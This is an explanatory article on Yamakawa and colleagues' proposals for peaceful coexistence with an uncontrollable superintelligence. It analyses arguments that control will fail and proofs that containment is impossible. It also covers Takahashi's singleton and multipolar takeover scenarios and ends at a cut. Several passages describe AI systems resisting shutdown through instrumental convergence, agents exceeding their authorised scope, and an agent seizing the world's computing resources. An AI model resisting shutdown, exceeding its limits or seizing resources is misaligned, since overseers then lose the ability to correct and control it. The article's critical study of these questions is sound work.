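# Japanese proposals for peaceful coexistence with superintelligence that cannot be controlled

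## What are the Japanese coexistence proposals, and who made them?

The Japanese coexistence proposals are papers, research agendas and public statements on how people could live alongside an artificial superintelligence if one arrives and nobody can control it. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, wrote most of them between 2015 and 2026, some alone and some with a few colleagues.

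Most work on the dangers of advanced AI tries to prevent superintelligence that cannot be controlled. Yamakawa wants people to prepare in advance for the possibility that this work fails. In *PSS 2025* (2024), a call for workshop papers, he described efforts to control and align AI as crucial, but also argued for preparation with an extreme illustration that he did not present as an estimate. If humanity's chance of survival were only 1%, work that raised it to 10% would multiply it by ten, so he wrote that the effort matters more the smaller the starting chance is. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because what counts is how many percentage points the work adds, and a rise from 1% to 10% adds nine, the same as a rise from 81% to 90%. Low odds leave more room for improvement, but they don't show that anyone knows how to improve them.

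### Four terms

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a society of AI systems, that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as versatile as a person that can handle problems its designers did not foresee.

Control means keeping an AI system within limits that people set and can enforce, including the power to correct it or switch it off. Alignment means making its goals and conduct fit human intentions or values. Either can exist without the other. People might securely contain a system with hostile goals, or be unable to stop a benevolent one.

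People disagree about whose values alignment should serve. Takahashi (2024), in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, compares a British government report's definition, which refers to the developer's values and intentions, with that of the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, which refers to "our collective interests". A system that perfectly served the company that developed it would satisfy the British definition but might well fail Tan's.

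Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI system whose goal is to map the ocean floor and one whose goal is to compose string quartets would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could pursue its goal once off. Both would also get further with more computers and electricity. Neither would need malice or a fear of death to act this way. The thesis matters a great deal to the Japanese authors because it lets them infer something about the motives of a superintelligence whose goals they cannot know. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) relied on it when he assumed that a lasting superintelligence would look after its own software and the hardware that supports it. He acknowledged that this was an inference from theory, and he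 had no observations of such a system.

### People and organisations

Yamakawa already wanted to build AGI when he took up the subject. He studied physics, took a doctorate in engineering at the University of Tokyo in 1992 and joined Fujitsu Laboratories the same year. In 2014 he founded an AI laboratory at Dwango, the internet company behind the video site Nico Nico Douga, and he directed the laboratory until March 2019. He has also been chief editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI).

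He worked mainly through the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit he helped found in 2015 and now chairs. Its members promote the open development of AGI modelled loosely on the brain, in which engineers build machine-learning modules and connect them somewhat as the brain connects its regions. In an interview published as the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa gave the group's target date as around 2030. He also gave two reasons for the method that bear on coexistence. He thought an AI that resembled the human brain would more easily come to share human behaviour and values, and that people would find it easier to communicate with, even after it had surpassed them. He also thought AGI would be less likely to become private property if many developers contributed to one open platform. The organisation's stated vision was a world in which AI exists "in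 harmony with humanity", so the wish for coexistence is older than the worry that control will fail.

Yutaka Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo, started the whole-brain work with Yuuji Ichisugi, a researcher at a national laboratory, and was vice-chair of the Initiative at the time of the interview. He also headed the JSAI's ethics group. Its guidelines for AI researchers include an unusual ninth principle, that future AI systems should also follow the researchers' ethical rules. Matsuo helped build these institutions, but others made the proposals.

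Koichi Takahashi is a computational biologist at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, and at Keio University. He worked on a robot system that, without human direction, found good conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. In 2017 he was co-representative of the Initiative, and he now chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that brings together researchers and others concerned with AI safety in Japan. Takahashi told a conference in June 2024 that Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI, and that its researchers played only a minor part in alignment research. ALIGN had about a hundred active volunteers at the time. Its interests extend well beyond coexistence. Takahashi's map of the field includes the alignment of today's models and the control of more capable future ones. The coexistence proposals belong to the map's most distant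 region, a harmonious society of people, present-day AI and AGI.

Two directors of ALIGN, Yusuke Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto, worked with Yamakawa on the 2024 proposals. Hayashi studied quantum entanglement in the early universe and around black holes before joining the Bank of Japan, according to *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile by the Tokyo arts centre CCBT. Okamoto, whom Kadoi names as a fellow board member in a post on the forum LessWrong, has addressed the question of rights for AI systems. Yamakawa's later work on machine ethics has three other co-authors: Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University, Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University and the company Kaname Project, and Ryutaro Ichise of the Institute of Science Tokyo.

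Much of this work first appeared through SIG-AGI, the AGI interest group of the JSAI. Yamakawa co-founded the group, which holds meetings and publishes technical reports where researchers can share early-stage ideas.

### The works in order

- July 2015: Yamakawa wrote a short vision of an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in its interview of October 2017.
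- 2018: At the JSAI's annual conference Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, set out four possible futures, and in the same session Yamakawa (2018), in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances*, argued that people must delegate some social rule-making to AI because rules will have to change faster than before.
- 2019: Yamakawa asked how a society of AI agents could stay at peace in "Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society", a journal article that the editors of the collection *Artificial Superintelligence* reprinted.
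- February 2023: Takahashi (2023) put his scenario paper online as a preprint.
- 2023: A preprint on the "life revolution" introduced a future in which digital life forms, AI systems that can maintain and reproduce themselves in the physical world, no longer need people.
- June 2024: Yamakawa proposed Post-Singularity Symbiosis, a research field on how people could survive and do well if they cannot control superintelligence as they wish.
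- 2024: Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, developed that proposal for SIG-AGI.
- 2025: Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, added the hypothesis that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, come to hold benevolent values.
- 3 March 2025: Yamakawa and six co-chairs held the first workshop on Post-Singularity Symbiosis in Philadelphia, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society.
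- 13 June 2025: Yamakawa issued *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) under his own name, a single sentence in favour of a shared life for people, AIs and other intelligences, and invited signatures.
- 4 December 2025: Yamakawa and Endo (2025) posted *Emergent Machine Ethics*, a paper that they wrote with Rzepka and Ichise on how ethical norms could arise from interaction among AIs and people.
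- 1 January 2026: Yamakawa became chair of the new Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter within ALIGN.
- 26 January 2026: The four authors of the ethics paper and four researchers from Manchester and Bergen held a workshop on machine ethics at the AAAI conference in Singapore.

Yamakawa (2026) left the chapter's mission to be written later in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*. The chapter's council has a chair and thirteen other members, including a legal philosopher, a phenomenologist and several brain and robotics researchers. The chapter relaunched its website on 1 March 2026.

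### The standing of the literature

Only the 2019 peacekeeping paper is a journal article. The rest are conference papers, technical reports, preprints and forum posts, and nearly all of them rely on argument, in the form of thought experiments, branching diagrams and lists of research topics. This is reasonable when nobody can yet run the decisive experiment, but it means that few outsiders have tested the reasoning in print. The forum post that launched Post-Singularity Symbiosis received one comment in its first year, from Okamoto, who was by then a co-author of the proposal.

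In the 2024 post, Yamakawa also supported several themes by citing his own papers, including the one from 2019. Agreement between two of his works therefore shows that he holds a steady view, but it is not independent support for that view.

The two workshops brought in more people. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, lists twelve accepted papers for the Philadelphia meeting, eight of them presented as talks. The guests included Roman Yampolskiy, an American researcher who argues that superintelligence is uncontrollable, the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, and Evan Miyazono, who heads the safety organisation Atlas Computing. Three months later, all three were among the nine early signatories of the manifesto. Endo won the prize for best paper. The circle is small, and the account of the day in the AAAI reports comes from Ryota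 Takatsuki, one of the workshop's co-chairs.

The workshop in Singapore was a somewhat harder test. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that 11 of the 23 submissions passed peer review, and twelve of the seventeen programme committee members worked outside Japan. But the workshop covered machine ethics as a whole, including much older research on the formal verification of ethical rules, so accepting those papers was not a judgment on the idea of coexistence with an uncontrolled superintelligence.

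Public support is harder to judge. More than 170 people had signed the manifesto when Yamakawa (2025), in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, announced a discussion evening for 15 July. He called the meeting partly because others hesitated to sign. Yamakawa's *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* lists three more such evenings before the end of the year. The manifesto is one hopeful sentence, so signing it is weak evidence that someone agrees with the arguments behind it. The early signatories included a manga artist and a science fiction writer as well as AI researchers.

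### The ecosystem of 2015

The earliest and shortest of these works is Yamakawa's vision of July 2015, which he abbreviated as EcSIA and described in a few sentences of his interview with the Future of Life Institute. In the future he considers desirable, a superintelligence watches over the balance between the happiness of all people and the survival of humankind. Society has become an ecosystem of various public AIs and augmented people, whose abilities technology has extended. This ecosystem is too large and complex for any human to understand completely. People can still control its basic directions, and in doing so they must ensure that everyone receives a proper share of the benefits and wealth it produces.

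Yamakawa doesn't explain in the vision itself why happiness and survival would need balancing, but his other answers in the interview suggest a reason. He saw the greatest danger in the growing number of decision-makers, human or artificial, with the power to destroy everyone. He compared it to a small room full of bombs, where ten people can watch and trust one another but ten billion cannot. In such a world, each person's freedom would threaten everyone's survival, so an overseer that weighed one against the other would clearly be useful.

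Yamakawa gave a separate argument for the mixed membership of the ecosystem. Technology changes society ever faster, and nobody can know in advance which ways of living will survive, so it is safer to have many. New combinations of people and AIs would add to the variety. He admitted that this protection involves a "significant sacrifice", since some of the variants will fail.

He also said, as "a very personal view", that intelligence is what deserves to last, and he imagined it spreading through space in artificial systems or modified organisms even if humans did not. This is in tension with the survival of humankind, one of the two goods in the 2015 text, because a future without people could be a success if intelligence is what counts.

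The weakest point of the vision is the claim that people would steer something they cannot understand. Central bankers do influence economies that no one fully understands, but they can at least observe whether prices respond. The ecosystem would contain a superintelligence with plans of its own, able to foresee the steering and perhaps to resist it or to shape what people wanted in the first place. Yamakawa named no mechanism that would keep people in charge of the basic directions. At a government symposium in Tokyo in March 2017, he had suggested a network kill switch as one way to limit the autonomy of AI systems that run in the cloud, so he still took enforceable limits seriously at the time. Seven years later, in Post-Singularity Symbiosis, he began from the premise that people cannot control a superintelligence as they wish.

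## Why do the authors expect human control to fail?

Yamakawa worries that people may be unable to restrain one another once many of them can destroy everyone, and that they may also be unable to restrain a superintelligence. Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the other. The danger from other people is a reason to want a powerful AI that keeps the peace, but such an AI could itself be a superintelligence that people can't restrain, which is a reason not to build it.

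### When many people can destroy everyone

In the 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa contrasted his small room full of bombs with a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear. People in the field can kill each other but are very unlikely to wipe out the whole group, because a spear doesn't reach far and the field is wide. Technology lengthens the reach of weapons, which in effect shrinks the field to a room. Yamakawa thought that distance had originally been humanity's greatest defence. He wanted AI to speed up space exploration partly so that people might again live further apart than their weapons could reach.

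He accepted that technology also improves defences, but he thought they would arrive late. Engineers build a new weapon before they look for a way to neutralise it, so he considered it inevitable that the power to destroy humanity would at times exceed the power to protect it. His examples were fleets of intercontinental missiles held by many countries and dangerous substances that people might make with nanotechnology and AI.

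Even if such periods are inevitable, the weapons may go unused during them. A few nuclear-armed states have lived for decades without a reliable defence against one another's missiles, and they have so far avoided nuclear war, partly because they fear retaliation. Yamakawa was considering millions of individuals, though, and fear of retaliation would probably restrain them less well because some could hide or would not mind dying.

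### A half-life for humanity

Yamakawa suggested measuring this danger by humanity's "half-life", the time after which the chance that humanity is still alive has fallen to one half. It would be calculated from the number of decision-makers who could wipe out humanity and the estimated share of them who would want to press "the big red button". He mentioned a model with 10 million people but gave no formula and no estimate of the share.

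The simplest model that fits his description has N people, each with the same small probability p of destroying everyone in a given year, and each acting independently of the rest. The chance that nobody acts in a year is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, which is very close to e^(−Np) when p is small. Over t years the chance of survival is e^(−Npt). It reaches one half when

t = ln 2 / (Np),

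where ln 2 is about 0.693.

If each of 10 million people has a yearly probability of one in a billion, Np is 0.01, which gives a risk of about 1% a year and a half-life of about 69 years. With the same probability per person, the half-life would be 69 million years for ten people and about 25 days for ten billion. The one-in-a-billion figure is hypothetical and only shows how a danger that is negligible for each person adds up.

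The result depends heavily on the assumption that people act independently. Suppose that each person still has a yearly probability of one in a billion, but that all 10 million always act together or not at all. The yearly risk to humanity is then also one in a billion, and the half-life is 693 million years. Independence is close to the worst case for a given p, because the yearly risk can never exceed N times p, however people influence one another. If the actors are AI systems, a million copies of one program may behave so similarly that they do not amount to a million separate chances of disaster. Influence can also increase the risk by raising p itself. For example, a political crisis could make everyone more willing to act in the same year.

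The formula also leaves out people who would try to stop the button from being pressed. If they stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the half-life in the illustration rises from 69 years to about 6,900. Yamakawa thought that accounting for the number of such people could make the calculation very complicated, and he concluded, "I am not sure how valuable it would be."

His doubt seems right. Nobody knows p to within several factors of ten, so the answer is just as uncertain. The model is still useful for showing that doubling the number of people who can destroy everyone halves the half-life if nothing else changes. Later in the interview he relied on this rougher idea, because counting the decision-makers with destructive power made more sense to him than estimating the risk from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has met alien life if it is common. He found that the paradox led to a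 gloomy conclusion and gave little guidance about what to do.

The argument from many actors also suggests a remedy that needs no superintelligence, keeping the number of those actors small. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, equipment and instructions, though this gets harder if AI systems can supply the missing knowledge. Yamakawa went further in his 2019 peacekeeping paper, writing that institutions such as the United Nations had not eradicated war and that it was therefore worth exploring whether advanced AI could keep the peace among people. But to survive, humanity needs to prevent only the wars and attacks that would kill everyone. It has done so thus far, though in a period when very few people had the power to carry them out. The argument from many actors is a good reason to look for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that an AI peacekeeper would be one.

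### The premise of 2024

Yamakawa's other worry became the foundation of Post-Singularity Symbiosis. In the 2024 proposal, Yamakawa divided the premise that people cannot control a superintelligence as they wish into three prerequisites:

- "Superintelligence arrival realism": a superintelligence beyond human control will very probably emerge, because the technology is becoming more feasible and people will find it difficult to halt its development.
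- "Superintelligence-centered long-termism": a superintelligence that survives will be motivated to maintain its software and the hardware that supports it.
- "Conditional preservation of human values": people should accept these conditions and look for ways to adapt and survive while keeping their present values as far as possible.

The statement about arrival is a forecast, the one about motives is an inference from instrumental convergence, and the one about values is an aim, so together they don't form a proof. Yamakawa builds the loss of control into his forecast by describing the superintelligence that will arrive as beyond human control. The reasons he gives there, technical progress and the difficulty of stopping it, support the claim that a superintelligence will arrive but not the claim that people would fail to control it.

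The claim about motives partly fills this gap by explaining why the system might resist being switched off. But a system that wants to resist may still fail, so the argument also needs a reason to think it could succeed.

In 2017 Yamakawa had given speed as a reason. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that AI would match one person in 2029 and all of humanity combined around 2045. Yamakawa thought getting from the first level to the second might take a few days or a few months instead of 16 years, because developers could run great numbers of human-level AIs as AI researchers, day and night. He also pointed to programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, which took only a few years to go from the level of top players to well beyond it. If he was right, people would have almost no time to notice and correct a mistake.

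The comparison with shogi is fairly weak evidence for this. Shogi has fixed rules and a program gets a result at the end of each game, while research often has to wait for experiments, equipment and materials. Yamakawa allowed for some of this by making an exception for bottlenecks such as a shortage of electricity to run so many systems.

### How much control would people lose?

The claim that people cannot control a superintelligence can be modest or very strong. The modest version is that people can enforce some limits but cannot reliably get what they want. For example, they might be able to slow the system's expansion but not correct its goals. A stronger version is that they cannot enforce any limits. An even stronger version is that they cannot influence the system at all, so nothing they build into it, teach it or offer it affects what it does.

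Yamakawa's phrase "as it wishes", where "it" means humanity, commits him only to the modest reading. He has to reject the strongest reading, that nobody could influence a superintelligence, because his research programme includes attempts to guide one. He could accept that people would be unable to enforce limits on it, since a small country that cannot coerce its neighbour can still persuade it or trade with it.

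Yamakawa, Endo, Rzepka and Ichise gave a fuller argument in their December 2025 paper on emergent machine ethics, where they named three limits of control. The most familiar is the scale of supervision. Many developers train AI models with human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. The four authors accept that this works at an early stage, but they expect it to fail when people can no longer understand or evaluate what the system produces, as when a rater must choose between two engineering designs that no engineer could follow.

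This is a good reason to doubt that unaided people could get exactly what they want from a superintelligence. But they may still be able to enforce some limits, because someone who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may be able to cut its power. The argument also doesn't rule out supervision with the help of other AI systems. People would need a reason to trust those systems, but to dismiss this option the four authors would have to argue that no such reason exists.

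They next argue that human values change, so a system with values fixed in advance would eventually be out of date. A superintelligence built by the people of 1800 might still defend slavery. This is a convincing objection to permanently fixed values but an odd one to control, which includes the power to correct a system later. People have more reason to want that power if their values may change.

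The remaining limit is that when many advanced agents interact, the group may behave in ways that none of its members' designers intended. For example, two shops could each use a harmless pricing program that responds to the other's prices, and together the programs could push prices far above what either owner would have chosen. Of the three limits, this one depends least on speculation about superintelligence, because fairly simple systems can already interact in this way. It supports the claim that people who control each agent may still not control the group. But they can often restrict the group in some ways, as regulators do when they suspend trading on a stock exchange. The same problem applies to the societies of AI agents in which the authors place their hopes.

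The authors stated each of these limits in a few sentences, without experiments or derivations, and concluded that control becomes infeasible in the era of superintelligence. Their arguments support a claim closer to Yamakawa's 2024 wording. If the arguments are right, people would often fail to get what they want from a superintelligence, but they might still be able to influence it and enforce some limits on it.

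Yamakawa (2024) also objected to control on moral grounds. In the abstract *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), he criticised alignment research for assuming that people would control superintelligence as a mere tool. He thought that future AI systems might respond to their circumstances with something like pain or discomfort. If they did, he wrote, humans should recognise their sovereignty and dignity as they would those of a new people. If he is right, controlling such systems might be wrong, but that doesn't show that it would be impossible.

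### How the position hardened

In 2015 Yamakawa expected people to steer the basic direction of a society full of AI, and in March 2017 he suggested the network kill switch. Even then his views did not fit together well, because an AI that overtook all of humanity within days would leave little time to use the switch.

By 2019 he expected people to have a smaller role. In the peacekeeping paper he wrote that as an AI system became faster, people could control fewer of its operations, so a society of AI agents would have to remain stable without human help. He still thought human operators could assist at the beginning. But he worried that they might influence the system's decisions arbitrarily, so he now regarded human control partly as a source of error.

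In 2024 Yamakawa adopted the loss of human control as his working assumption. Post-Singularity Symbiosis lists, as one research topic, how to make a superintelligence robust against disasters, accidents and attacks. Yamakawa suggested that one way to test this robustness was to deceive the superintelligence into thinking that humanity had various kill switches. He warned that such methods could destroy trust between humanity and the superintelligence.

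He also conceded that people might never need the results of his research. Superintelligence might take more than a hundred years to perfect, humanity might boldly decide to stop developing it, and there was a "non-zero possibility" that someone would find a revolutionary way to control an intelligence superior to our own. He still recommended the research as a prudent preparation, because AI was progressing rapidly and other countermeasures were difficult.

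Most of the later statements are qualified. When Yamakawa and colleagues developed the proposal in 2024, they wanted to protect people "even if we cannot control superintelligence", which allows for a loss of control without predicting it. In the 2025 paper on an alliance for intelligence advancement, Yamakawa wrote that advanced AI could "potentially exceed human control". When he announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in June 2025, he warned that one-sided control measures "may lose effectiveness" as AI becomes more general and autonomous, and that it was dangerous to rely on them alone. He and his co-authors called continued control infeasible without such a qualification only in the machine ethics paper of December 2025.

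Yamakawa's plans changed more than his forecasts. At the first discussion evening about the manifesto, he described a transition from human-led to collaborative and then to AI-led governance, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. Human groups trusted by AIs would help lead this transition. In 2024 he had treated the loss of human control as a danger to prepare for, but under this plan people would deliberately give up the leading role. A government that hands over power by agreement can set terms and choose the moment, which is usually impossible after losing a war. Yamakawa's reasons for expecting control to fail do not by themselves justify a voluntary handover, which would also require evidence that the AIs were fit to govern.

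### Has anyone proved that control is impossible?

If someone could prove mathematically that nobody can control a superintelligence, Yamakawa would have a much stronger foundation. The best-known attempt relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended this result to harmful programs. They argued as follows:

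1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any ordinary program, isolated from the world, and write a new program that first runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if the ordinary program finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the ordinary program finishes. No procedure can reveal this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

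They defined successful containment as stopping a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and otherwise letting it act. This would require the perfect checker, so they concluded that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

The proof about the checker is sound, but it covers much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that judges every possible program correctly, with no false alarms. A cautious checker, which blocks every program it cannot show to be safe, remains possible. Such a checker would still be safe, but it would block many harmless programs, perhaps including every useful superintelligence.

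Engineers also do not have to deal with every possible program, because they can choose to build one whose behaviour they can prove things about. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers already verify restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would need to be too general, and would take in too much of the state of the world, for these methods to work. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

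One of their own examples shows that people can solve a particular case that matters to them even when no general procedure exists. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size in a very simple computer language. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 mathematicians had not settled the case of five-state programs. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it with a computer-checked proof.

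The theorem also applies to programs with no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. Their doubt is fair, but it rests on the system's power and adaptability, neither of which is part of the mathematics.

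Yampolskiy (2020) made a broader case in *On Controllability of AI*. He spoke at the Japanese group's 2025 workshop, and Yamakawa's 2024 proposal cites one of his earlier books. Yampolskiy considered only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and left easier cases for later work. He granted that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy distinguished several kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks exercise would do them good. As the passenger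 decides less, the car does more of what it judges to be helpful. Yampolskiy concluded that people cannot have both safety and control. If they stay in charge, they may give foolish or malicious orders, and if the AI is in charge, they have lost control.

Anyone who commands a superintelligence could use it to kill everyone, so giving more people control over it would increase the number of possible attackers. But Yampolskiy's choice between human and machine rule leaves out arrangements in which several people must agree to a dangerous order, or in which a machine may refuse an order but may not start anything on its own. These arrangements would not guarantee safety, but they would reduce the danger from a single malicious commander.

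Yampolskiy considered such improvements insufficient because, where human existence is concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that they would not make people completely safe, but people have never been completely safe from anything, and the half-life calculation suggests that partial safety is possible. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, humanity's half-life would increase from about 69 years to about 690.

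Yampolskiy also argued that computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody had done so for the control of AI. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible, and he quotes two researchers who warn against that inference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, distinguished a proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that." Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is. Neither showed that control is possible. The formal arguments rule out a perfect guarantee for every program, but the chances of controlling any particular superintelligence remain unknown.

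### Evidence from present systems

Nobody can yet test these claims on a superintelligence, so people have to rely on evidence from weaker systems. When overseers find and correct a fault in a present-day model, they show that control can work while people can still judge the model's behaviour. This is useful, but it is weak evidence against the machine ethics paper, whose four authors expect control to work at that stage.

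An incident in which an agent exceeds the scope its operators authorised can be more informative about whether humans could control a superintelligence, because a more capable agent would presumably be harder to contain. If the operators left a connection open by mistake, they can close it, and the incident is mainly evidence of carelessness. If the agent found a way through a barrier that competent engineers had tested, the incident supports Yamakawa's fear. Carelessness is still some evidence for that fear, since the people who would have to contain a superintelligence will make mistakes too.

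Yamakawa's claim that people will find it difficult to halt development is easier to check because it is about companies and governments. In 2023 he attributed the difficulty to competition, since a leading developer that slows down may lose its lead and countries fear economic and military disadvantage. Earlier that year the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the most advanced systems, and he observed that such efforts had not stopped development.

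If a developer paused its own training or held back a model for safety reasons, that would be evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because it would show that a developer can stop despite competition. It would be much weaker evidence that humanity can stop for good, since one company can resume after a few weeks and its competitors can use the time to catch up. Preventing superintelligence altogether would require every capable developer to stop permanently, including those that start later with cheaper computers.

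Temporary pauses might still matter a good deal. In the same 2023 work, Yamakawa accepted that people might control a superintelligence for a limited period, and he counted this as success while it lasted. A pause that gave engineers time to repair their safeguards could lengthen that period, even if development later resumed.

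## Will there be one superintelligence or many?

If people lose control of superintelligence, what happens next may depend on how many superintelligences there are. If there is only one, without rivals, no one could restrain it, so the outcome would depend on its goals. Several might restrain one another, and people might find allies among them, but they might also fight. Yamakawa hopes that AIs will keep the peace among themselves or restrain harmful AIs, both of which require more than one AI.

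*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, adds that having many AIs would give people a chance to learn from mistakes. If the first powerful AI takes over everything, its builders have to get its goals right on the first attempt. If many AIs have roughly equal power, people can correct mistakes made in the first when they build the second. But AIs that spend resources on people may grow more slowly than AIs that don't, so the indifferent ones could gradually outcompete the others, even if all of them started out friendly.

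### Takahashi's four outcomes

The Japanese authors took much of their vocabulary for this question from Takahashi's scenario paper of 2018. Takahashi distinguished four outcomes:

- Singleton, or single ruler: one agent keeps improving itself, as if there were no upper limit, until it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Multipolar: outside factors such as international treaties hold agents back before any of them gains that advantage. One of them might still gain it later, for example after a shift in power.
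- Ecosystem: machine performance reaches a limit before any agent can gain the advantage, and the result is a network of agents that coexist and depend on one another.
- Upper bound: machines designed by people reach a fundamental limit and never learn to operate without human instructions.

Takahashi took the singleton and multipolar scenarios from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority for "complete world domination". Takahashi defined it more specifically, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. This standard is very demanding, because an agent might conquer the world without meeting it if its opponents never found their best moves. Takahashi's reasons for thinking the advantage is hard to gain are therefore somewhat weaker reasons for thinking a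 takeover is hard.

He also assumed from the start that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Both assumptions favour the conclusion that there will be many agents.

### Six constraints

Takahashi named six constraints that determine which of these outcomes occurs. The upper-bound scenario depends mainly on autonomy, by which he meant the versatility to cope with exceptions and changing surroundings. He argued that no physical law rules this out, because if the mind is entirely physical, a system that computes the same things as the brain's connections would have the brain's abilities. He thought it was still unclear whether anyone could develop such a system at a realistic cost.

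People who can't design a human-level machine might still design a lesser one that improves itself. Takahashi's test for this ability is whether an agent can design a faster or cleverer agent without using more computing power. How hard this is depends largely on whether a mind divides into modules. Suppose a mind has ten parts, with ten possible versions of each. If every part affects all the others, a designer may have to search ten billion combinations, but if each part can be improved separately, 100 tests are enough. Easier self-improvement lets a leading agent pull away faster, which favours a single ruler.

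Energy is another constraint. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Takahashi estimated that one arithmetic operation must therefore use roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, although his own inputs give a tenth of that or less. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, so physics allows machines at least a thousand times as efficient as the brain. He concluded that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. That makes a single ruler more expensive to run but hardly prevents one, since on his figures a machine no more efficient than the brain could do the work of a million brains on 10 megawatts.

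Once an agent is using its hardware as efficiently as it can, it needs better hardware to improve further. Developing that hardware is slow because the agent must test new designs by experiment, and an experiment can't run faster than the physical process it studies. Simulation often doesn't help, because a computer usually needs longer to simulate matter in fine detail than the real process takes. These delays give rivals time to catch up, which makes a world of many agents more likely.

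The difficulty of prediction limits an agent's relative advantage. If agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, one can dominate the others only by predicting their actions further ahead than the time they need to respond. If each further move multiplies the possibilities by ten, an agent with a thousand times more computing power can see only three moves further. Takahashi inferred that a slight lead in intelligence would help an agent little, and that an agent would have to be superior by orders of magnitude to dominate safely.

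That inference works for problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Takahashi also mentioned polynomial problems, where extra computing power helps much more. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousand times the power lets an agent handle a problem about 32 times as large. The argument also stops applying once one agent has far more matter and energy than the rest.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a related reason to doubt that one system could predict all the others. Other agents adapt to a newly deployed system, so the conditions it trained for no longer hold, and making it larger is unlikely to solve the problem. However, an agent that quickly disables its rivals has less need to know how they would have adapted. Takahashi similarly allowed that an agent might gain a temporary lead by luck and turn it into a decisive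 advantage before the others caught up.

The last constraint, locality, comes from the speed of light. A signal takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so an agent spread over the whole planet would react slowly compared with a rival in one building. It could put copies of itself everywhere, but results in computer science show that when communication between the copies fails, they cannot guarantee both an immediate answer and agreement. Takahashi accepted that they can often avoid this problem by waiting. Locality makes it harder for one AI to dominate distant AIs, but it gives people very little protection, because the signal's journey is shorter than the response time of the human brain, which he put at about 100 milliseconds.

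To become the single ruler, an agent has to overcome or avoid all of these constraints. Takahashi described two routes. In an outward intelligence explosion, the agent seizes most of the world's computing resources. In an inward one, it keeps rebuilding its own hardware so that its lead grows exponentially. If an agent could take either route, whether the world has a single ruler or is multipolar may depend on how well designers can limit AIs' tendency to acquire resources. Takahashi gave no probabilities and said he was not trying to predict the future. The physical limits in his paper are well established, but his claims about how agents would behave under them are untested.

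### What interdependence adds

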